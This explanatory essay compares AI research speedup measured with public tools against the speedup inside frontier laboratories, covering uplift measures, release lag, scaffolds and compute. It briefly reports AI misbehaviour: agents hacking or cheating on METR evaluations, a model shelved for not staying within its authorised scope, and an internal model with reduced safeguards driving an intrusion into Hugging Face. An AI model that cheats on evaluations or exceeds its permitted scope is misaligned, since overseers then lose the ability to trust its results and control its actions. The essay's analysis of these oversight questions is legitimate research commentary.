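# The gap between AI research speedup measured on public tools and speedup inside frontier laboratories

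## What AI research speedup means and who can measure it

Researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems use those systems to write code, set up experiments and analyse results, and that work goes into the next generation of models. AI research speedup is the factor by which this use of AI raises the pace of a whole laboratory's progress. A speedup of 2 means that the laboratory gets as far in one year as it would have in two without AI.

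Estimates of the speedup factor differ widely, partly because most people who study AI's effect on technical work can only study products on the market. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in February on trials of how publicly available AI tools change the time software developers need for a task. That spring, Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not put on general sale. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commentary from the AI safety group Redwood Research, judged the model much better than anything the public could use. Anthropic surveyed its staff and reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but gave almost no detail about the survey. METR could not have tested Mythos Preview in its trials, and nobody outside Anthropic could check the company's figure.

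Mythos Preview was an unreleased model, meaning that only the developer, or the developer and a few partners, could use it. A public model is one that people outside the developer can use. Laboratory staff may also have a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and lets it work in many steps. They may also have more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. Someone who can run several hundred copies of a model can get much more work out of it than someone who can run only one.

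### Uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

Uplift is the factor by which access to AI raises a person's speed or the value of their output. The gains in speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do, as well as how quickly they do them. To account for this, METR defined three measures in a May 2026 note. "Old tasks" are what a worker would do on a typical day before AI was available. "New tasks" are what the same worker does on a typical day once AI is available, including tasks done without it.

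- Uplift on old tasks is the time that the old tasks took before AI, divided by the time that the same tasks take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time that the new tasks would have taken before AI, divided by the time that they take now.
- Uplift in value is the value of what the worker produces with AI, divided by the value of what the worker produced before, with the worker free to change the mix of tasks.

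METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly, and so now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

The old tasks took eight hours and would now take six, an uplift of 1.33. The new tasks take eight hours and would have taken twelve, an uplift of 1.5. Measuring uplift in value requires an assumption about what the work is worth. METR defines value as the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so an engineer who neglects either one produces little value. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41. METR also works through a more extreme example, in which a pull request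 that used to take five hours now takes one.

| Measure | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Uplift on old tasks understates the gain in value because it leaves out what engineers gain by shifting time towards work that AI has sped up. Uplift on new tasks overstates the gain because it counts the time that work would have taken without AI, even if nobody would have attempted it then. METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", something a person does only because AI has made it quick. On such tasks, the uplift can be enormous while the gain in value is slight. Economists get the same pair of bounds when they estimate a change in the cost of living from the old shopping basket and from the new one.

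The ordering holds only if workers know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR acknowledges that real workers may misjudge how much AI helps, or may use it now to learn it for later, and either could reverse the order.

Survey results depend heavily on which measure the question uses. Someone who answers "how long would this week's work have taken you without AI?" is estimating uplift on new tasks, normally the largest of the three. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the tools of March 2026, with separate questions on speed and value. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording.

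### Why a large gain on some work is a small gain overall

Suppose that AI speeds up a share f of a person's work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone. Call the original time 1. The untouched part still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated part takes f/s, so the speedup of the whole is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI triples the speed of 40% of the work (f = 0.4, s = 3), the total time falls to 0.6 + 0.133 = 0.733, and S is about 1.36. Raising s to 10 increases S to 1.56, but even if the AI did its share instantly, S would only reach 1.67, because the other 60% would take as long as before. Raising f to 0.8 while keeping s at 3 gives an S of 2.14. This matters when comparing public and unreleased models, because a stronger model may well do the same tasks faster and also take on tasks that the weaker one could not do. A study of the weaker model would then understate both f and s for the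 stronger one.

The formula gives the uplift on old tasks, so it assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. The answer can change a good deal if they don't. For the engineer who spends half the day on pull requests and does them twice as fast, the formula gives 1.33. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), whose estimate METR discusses in its note, assumed that people use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%, a factor of 5. They allowed for some shift of effort towards the tasks Claude speeds up and estimated a productivity gain of around 17%. The bottleneck formula gives about 10% with the same inputs. METR suspects that even 17% is likely too high, because people bring Claude the requests it is good at, and a factor of 5 on those requests may not hold for the whole category of work they come from.

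Counts of output have the same problem. Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared code as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies about researchers' output, in a post whose conclusions some of his colleagues dispute. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of research needs code and other work in a fixed ratio, then even instant coding could only double the amount of research, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise is impossible under those assumptions, so either researchers now use much more code for each result or much of the extra code is less useful than the old code was. In both cases, the count of code overstates the gain in research.

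### From one person to a whole laboratory

A laboratory's progress depends on more than the speed of its staff. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and some of the improvement in models comes simply from spending more compute on training them. Redwood Research set out a rough model of how the pieces combine. It starts from a hypothetical choice: a company can keep its AI tools, or it can give them up and have every employee work X times faster at everything, meetings included. The X at which the company would be indifferent is what Redwood calls serial labour acceleration. It is close in spirit to METR's uplift in value, applied to the whole staff. (Hiring X times as many people would be worth much less.)

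In Redwood's model, the pace of research on better algorithms is proportional to serial labour acceleration to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. If staff become four times faster and compute stays the same, algorithmic research goes about 2.15 times faster. Redwood attributes around two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the remaining third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. The laboratory's overall speedup is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

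Redwood says its exponents are guesses. It considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those the same fourfold uplift gives a speedup of about 1.3 or 2.1. Estimates also differ on how much faster staff must work to double the pace of progress. Redwood's central figures imply about 5.3 times, and Redwood reads the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about 8. Anthropic stated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which taken literally is a factor of 40. Redwood doubted that the fourfold figure measured serial labour acceleration. Its low-confidence guess for that acceleration was about 1.55, which in its model speeds up the laboratory by less than 20%.

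So even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave the research speedup very uncertain. METR made a similar point that autumn about informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at up to twelvefold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain is not the same as a speedup of the whole company.

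### Measuring the pace from the models

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve, rather than studying the workers. Two measures are common. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which can include models it has not released.

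A steeper line on either measure means faster progress, at least on the sort of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI cautions that work whose correctness is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. More training compute, more staff or a single lucky idea would also make the line steeper, and separating their effects from AI's contribution requires data on headcount, computing power and experiments that only the laboratory has.

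Outsiders who look only at public models see just part of the trend. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who plots only Anthropic's public models can still argue that the company's pace has not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a sense of the rate of progress because most research happens within the frontier laboratories.

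### Thresholds that depend on the measurement

The size of the speedup matters partly because Anthropic has tied decisions to it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on which capabilities call for which precautions, includes a threshold at a doubled pace of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by that point the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Reaching the threshold would not automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic (2026) says only that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for legislation that includes "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement", to keep humans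 in the loop, in a post of 30 November 2026 that appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Legislators would need some estimate of the speed to judge whether any such limit was tight enough.

Readers of an earlier version of Anthropic's policy could take the "doubling" in its threshold to mean doubled researcher productivity. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant a doubled rate of overall progress in AI capabilities. The difference matters because, in Redwood's model, staff who work twice as fast speed up the laboratory by a factor of only about 1.3. Someone who mistook uplift for research speedup would raise the alarm far too early, and the company would take precautions it did not yet need.

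An estimate based on weaker tools than the laboratory uses understates the laboratory's speedup. Suppose the true speedup rises steadily from 1 to 2 over a year and keeps rising at that rate, while outside studies measure only half of the gain. The outside estimate then reaches 2 a year late, when the true speedup is already 3.

Measuring a speedup involves some delay even with complete data. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind the tested models is already over. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened to it. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Its August risk report had put the acceleration below a factor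 of 2. METR's evaluators had seen the private version of that report, and their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not. If those who leaned the other way were right, Anthropic's declaration came almost four months late, even though the company had all of its own data.

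## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

The release lag, which is the best unreleased model's lead time over the best public one, partly determines how much outside studies miss. It is probably the easiest part of the gap to measure, although it changes from week to week and depends on which companies are compared.

### Why developers use a model before they sell it

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo (2026) recounts in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary. OpenAI says it spent those months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model.

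Labs also test models by having staff use them, which can start before training ends. Late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots (copies of the model saved partway through), and more and more of them began using the model. Anthropic also made substantial use of Opus 4.7 before its release, and OpenAI's staff worked with a pre-final version of GPT-5.5. The time from the end of training to release therefore understates the staff's head start.

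A company also has to protect a public model against misuse, and how long this delays the release is partly its own choice. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which the UK's AI Security Institute rated the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* judged it about as good as Claude Mythos Preview at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse. Anthropic was still holding Mythos Preview back at the time.

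Large models are also expensive to serve. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times more, which suggests a model about five times larger. The company's researchers cannot use the chips that are answering customers' requests. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. If that is roughly right, a company short of chips gains more by using its best model internally than by selling it.

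Fear of copying is another reason to withhold a strong model. Competitors can train a cheaper model on its answers, a technique called distillation, but only if they have access to it. Another interviewee expected companies to use distillation themselves, keeping the large model in-house and selling smaller models distilled from it.

A company may launch a model sooner because it needs revenue or because a rival has just released something better, or it may delay the launch until it has enough chips to meet demand.

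### Unreleased models and models at work on research

Many writers use "internal deployment" for a model that only its developer can use. Pistillo defines it this way and adds that the exclusive access may be temporary or last for the model's whole life. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks" inside the laboratory. These are tasks that materially shape the laboratory's research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data and running evaluations.

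By the second definition, a model that anyone can buy counts as internally deployed if the developer also uses it to build the next one. A finished but unreleased model awaiting safety tests may contribute nothing to research. The part of a laboratory's speedup that outsiders cannot reproduce comes from unreleased models that its staff already use. Mythos Preview was one such model, since Anthropic reported that staff used it widely in the later stages of its development.

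Even when a laboratory and its customers have the same model, they may not have the same version. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal systems commonly have reduced safeguards, wider permissions and very little outside visibility. A prominent example is IM1, an internal research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards when the model became the main driver of an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

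Such differences probably matter little for ordinary programming, which public models rarely refuse, but they matter more for security work. Wider permissions could help with almost anything, because an agent that can start its own experiments doesn't have to wait for a person.

### METR's estimate of two months

The usual figure for the release lag comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March. It puts the internal frontier about two months ahead of the public one on average.

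METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) bases its assessment of those models on six benchmarks (four of them METR's own), information from the companies about how they used AI agents, and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program, the agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

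A single number for the lag hides differences between tasks. A model can be two months ahead on programming tasks with clear tests but barely ahead on choosing which experiment to run. The scores also need careful interpretation, because METR found that the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

The size of the lead also depends on whether a company's best internal model is compared with its own best public model or with the best model anyone sells. The industry-wide comparison is the relevant one for judging outside studies, because outside researchers can buy from any company. By that measure, GPT-5.5 shortened Mythos Preview's lead, at least in hacking, without any action by Anthropic. A company that trails the field may even have an internal model weaker than the ones its rivals sell, so its staff would have no head start.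 An average over four companies can therefore combine a long lead at one with a short lead, or none, at another.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and put Opus 4.7 on general sale on 16 April. The system card for Opus 4.7, its accompanying technical report, compares the two newer models with the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on the AECI. That trend rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the trend, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it.

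Allowing for the nine days between them, Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points ahead of the model Anthropic had just released. That is about four months of progress at the old rate, so even just after a release, Anthropic's release lag, measured by capability, was around twice METR's average. The estimate is rough, because both scores have error bars and Mythos Preview may have been a one-off jump.

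Published analysis also lagged. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report's claims nor the review's own apply to Mythos Preview. Outsiders could not learn from either document how much the newer model was contributing to Anthropic's research.

By the autumn Anthropic had several unreleased models at once. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October, and its report calls the models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. When METR published its report on 5 November, Model 2 had been complete for three to four months, Model 3 for one to three, and Model 4 for about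 two at most.

These ages aren't release lags, because Anthropic kept releasing models during those months, including Opus 5.5 in September, and a new public model can match an older unreleased one. The dates show that Anthropic was finishing a new model every month or two while older ones were still unreleased. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, so keeping models unreleased isn't new.

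OpenAI also held models back. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A shelved model has no release date, so the only way to measure its lead is to compare its capabilities with those of public models. In October, according to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model that it had not released. Outsiders could check the proofs but had no way to find out how good the model was at designing experiments or writing training code.

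### Why the lag rises and falls

Public capability moves in steps. The lag between a company's public and unreleased models drops when the company releases a model, then grows again as internal work continues.

Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily, and the company releases a model every T days that is d days behind the internal best when it comes out. The public model's lag is then d days on release day, grows by one day per day to d + T just before the next release, and averages d + T/2.

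In the newsletter article *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) gives average intervals between releases. Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026 up to the summer. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. If releases are 29 days apart and public models lag unreleased ones by an average of two months, or about 61 days, the lag would be about 46 days just after a release and about 75 days just before the next.

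Most of the average lag in this example comes from d, the time a model spends in testing and preparation while staff already have something better. With the same d and the 2024 interval of 116 days, the average lag would have been nearly three and a half months. Faster releases have already removed most of the lag they can, and halving the interval again, to about two weeks, would shorten the average by only another week.

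The example probably understates how much the gap varies. Some releases are small, cheap models that don't raise the best level available to the public, so the interval between releases that do is longer than 29 days. For the same two-month average, a longer interval means a shorter d and wider swings in the gap. Internal progress also comes in steps, as the arrival of Mythos Preview showed.

The measured lag therefore depends on when it is measured. METR's report covered February and March 2026. Opus 4.6 came out at the start of that period, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a week after it ended. If staff were using Mythos Preview by March, Anthropic's lag would have been much longer at the end of the period than at the beginning.

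### Converting months into capability

A lag in months says little until one knows how fast models improve. If the time horizon doubles every D months and the lag is L months, the internal model's horizon is longer than the public model's by a factor of

2^(L/D).

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, and public models lag internal ones by two months, the best internal model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long (2^(2/4)) as the best public one. For example, if the best public model has a 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks, the best internal model would have the same success rate on tasks of about fourteen hours.

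The result depends on the doubling time. METR's older estimate was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, reports that METR had already suggested the doubling time may have been three to five months since 2024. The table gives the factor for METR's average lag and for a four-month lag like the one estimated above for Anthropic in April.

| Doubling time | Lag of 2 months | Lag of 4 months |
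|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| 4 months | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 5 months | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| 7 months | 1.22 | 1.49 |

The sawtooth in the lag also affects this factor. With a four-month doubling time, a lag that varies between 46 and 75 days gives a factor between about 1.3 and 1.5.

The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so a two-month lead is about 2.5 points (15 × 2/12).

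Outsiders can check this against a lag they can measure. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Since January 2026 the open models have lagged by four months on average, with an average score gap of 8 points. At 15 points a year, four months should come to only 5 points. Epoch AI adds that 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, twice the open models' average lag.

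This is probably partly because the frontier moves in jumps. A strong new closed model immediately widens the gap in points but hardly changes the lag in months, counted from the day closed models first passed the open model's score. If unreleased models lead public ones in the same way, a two-month lead could mean a gap of about 4 points rather than 2.5.

All of these conversions assume that internal models improve at the same rate as public ones, so that the internal trend is the public trend shifted to an earlier date. They also assume that benchmarks still separate the strongest models properly. This second assumption is becoming doubtful, because the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The conversions also ignore any difference in scaffold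 or computing power between the laboratory and its customers.

A horizon 1.4 times as long mainly brings more tasks within the model's reach, which raises f, the bottleneck formula's term for the share of work that AI speeds up. It doesn't make staff 1.4 times as fast, and how much f rises depends on how many of a researcher's tasks are just beyond the public model's limit. The gain could be large if many of them take between ten and fourteen hours, or close to nothing if the remaining work is mostly meetings and judgement calls.

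### Whether the lag will widen

Field and colleagues asked researchers about future releases in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, including eleven who worked or had worked at frontier AI companies and nine academics. They deliberately defined the systems in question broadly, as AI able to contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier models.

Twenty interviewees gave a clear view on whether companies would release such systems. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for instance that it would vary by company. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, 17 of all 25, but for the looser claim that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves.

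These numbers are weak evidence about the future, and the interviewees' reasons are more useful. Fewer than one in seven invitees took part, and the researchers found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in twelve interviews, was that selling a model that speeds up AI research also speeds up competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned limited computing power, and six mentioned security and the risk of copying. But ten mentioned financial pressure to release models. A startup founder argued that holding a model back is expensive, and that laboratories must show investors growing revenue to raise another $20 billion every year. Seven thought governments might step in to stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves. Some also pointed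 out that insiders leak and companies like to boast, although outsiders who learned of a model this way still couldn't test it.

Events since then best fit the mixed answers. One interviewee had predicted that companies would keep a large model and sell weaker ones, and Anthropic largely did this when it kept Mythos Preview off the market and sold Opus 4.7. The financial argument has also held up. Release intervals have shortened a great deal, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale while a comparable Anthropic model was still unavailable.

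Competition from open-weight models adds to the pressure to release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that the leading open-weight models now match closed systems released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. If a company waits too long to release a model, customers may be able to get a similar one for free.

The main argument for a wider lag is that the more AI speeds up research, the more a company gains by keeping its best model to itself and using its chips for research instead of serving customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that the models a company uses today shape what it can sell later. A company with a long lead could use it to extend the lead. Safety decisions could also widen the lag, even if the company does not intend it, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

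I don't think this evidence supports picking one side, since money and secrecy are both growing motives. But the gap in capability can widen even if the lag stays at two months. If the pace of progress doubles, two months is worth 5 index points instead of 2.5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace has roughly doubled at Anthropic.

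A widening lag also makes progress look slower to outsiders than it is. If the lag grows from two months to four over a year, public models gain only ten months' worth of internal progress in that year, so their trend line rises at five-sixths of the true rate. Something similar may already be happening at Anthropic, where Infobae reports that adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

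## What laboratory researchers have besides a stronger model

Even if a laboratory released every model on the day it finished training, its own researchers would probably still get more out of the model than customers would. They have scaffolds built around the company's code and experiments, inference compute that the company pays for, and the capacity to run many agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) at once. Their agents can read internal documents and data, and some of their colleagues trained the model. Outsiders can't observe these advantages directly, but public experiments show how much some of them change the same model's results.

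### Scaffolds

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

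The harnesses differ in what information they keep over a game's many moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. The table gives Astra's scores at each reasoning level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
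|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW noted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% run. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter.

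OpenAI had found the likely reason two months earlier, while investigating why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly on these games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

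OpenAI sells both settings to any developer and uses them in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. The experiment therefore compares a deliberately generic test with an ordinary product, and a study of engineers who use Codex would already include the benefit. Outsiders can fit scaffolds to models too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its toolkit, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. The model's official score is 30.16%.

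A better scaffold does not always help this much. Puzzle games reward memory because a move makes sense only in light of earlier ones. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes an agent that works on open mathematical problems and has persistent memory, a to-do list and helper agents, as well as an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In earlier tests on a different set of open conjectures, neither the richer scaffold nor the library made the agent more accurate than a basic one with minimal tools. Adamczewski and Bloom kept both in case future models make better use of them.

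Research on AI models lies somewhere between these cases. Like the games, a project that runs for weeks depends on remembering what has already failed. But the games have fixed rules and goals, and the player sees the result of each move at once, whereas an experiment can take days and give a noisy answer. No public experiment has compared a laboratory's own scaffold with a commercial one on that kind of work.

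### Inference compute

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark provides the best public data on what more spending buys. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 open ones that he considered important and difficult. AI models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. In the official test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt per problem and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

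Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied scaffolds. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

An accounting error in the official test adds a useful data point. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the model at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Failed attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really spent between $545 and $572. The extra money brought one more solution, at $405, which Epoch AI left out of the official score. The results at three levels of spending are therefore roughly these:

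| Total spending | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2 |
| $37,000 | 3 |
| Over $220,000 | 5 |

The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each, and the last two about $90,000 each. The returns clearly diminish, although luck plays a large part with so few solutions, and the extra attempts changed the scaffold as well as the budget.

Most of the money was spent on failed attempts. Astra's 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, roughly 2% of the total, and the cheapest solution cost $47. Someone who knew in advance which problems Astra could solve could have had all five solutions for under $2,000, but nobody knew, so the real cost includes every attempt.

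Repeated attempts help when the model has a moderate chance of success each time. If it solves a problem with probability p, and attempts are independent, n attempts solve it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Astra solved one of the problems in one of three attempts. If its true chance of success per attempt on that problem is one third, at least one of three attempts will succeed 70% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 98% of the time. But Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, and all of them failed. If the chance per attempt on such a problem were 1%, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of solving it. At $550 an attempt, they would cost $55,000 for one problem and about $3.5 million for all 63 that Astra left unsolved. A laboratory might well think this worthwhile, but few outside researchers could pay for it.

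By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by proofs from OpenAI's unreleased model that were published that month. It isn't possible to tell how much of that progress came from a better model and how much from spending. Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about how they got their most impressive mathematical results. Adamczewski and Bloom add that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", because companies don't report the problems their models failed to solve.

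The test probably understates the models' mathematical ability, since a correct argument can be very laborious to write in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of a famous Erdős conjecture was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. But the models received well-chosen questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

METR ran a test closer to AI research, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. In that test, at least, a generous budget didn't make up for what the models lacked. METR very tentatively estimates that human contributors need about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed. At $150 an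 hour, that is about $2,500, so $10,000 would pay people for an improvement of around 4%.

### Agents in parallel

Anthropic has given the clearest figure for scale inside a laboratory. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Any agents on other platforms would be additional. The figure doesn't show how many people were directing the agents, or how many were helpers started by other agents.

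Astra's successful Erdős attempts took 287 hours of working time in all, at about $16 an hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost an outsider roughly $480,000 an hour, or about $11.5 million a day. The cost to Anthropic could be far lower, because the company doesn't pay list prices and many agents spend time waiting for tests or experiments to finish.

thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as writing that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. Wildeford gave no source, and nobody has confirmed the figure. It could be about right for a whole company compared with one customer, since Anthropic reported 30,000 agents, 10,000 times as many as a customer running three. It is much less plausible for one researcher compared with one customer, which is the comparison that matters for uplift. If just 100 researchers each ran 10,000 agents, Anthropic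 would need a million agents, over 30 times the number it reported.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an experiment that tested how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The expected results ranged from the weak model's own performance to that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the two in a week. Claude agents that worked in parallel and shared their findings closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined working time and for about $18,000 of compute.

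The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment compared agents with people but didn't compare many agents with a single agent, so the benefit of running agents in parallel remains unknown. The experiment cost $18,000, so an outside group could afford to repeat it.

### Internal documents and the people who trained the model

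An agent inside a laboratory can work directly on the laboratory's systems. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix. The company says this work would normally have taken two to three days.

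Any company can give an agent access to its own systems, but this may help more in AI research, because so much of the relevant knowledge is unpublished. The contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. A laboratory has years of records of such failures, and agents that can search them could avoid repeating many. The finding that the mathematics library made no difference to accuracy is weak evidence against this, because the library held published papers, which the models may already have seen in training.

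Laboratory researchers have colleagues who trained the model and know the conditions it was trained to work under. OpenAI's staff could see what was wrong with the ARC-AGI-3 harness partly because they had trained their models to keep their reasoning through a conversation. The company says it had seen the same problem before, when a generic harness that dropped the reasoning caused a low score on a public benchmark. Outsiders can use such knowledge once the company publishes it, as OpenAI did in July, about four months after the benchmark's launch. Staff can also use a model's failures on their own work to improve the next round of training, which few customers can do.

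### Why extra agents help less and less

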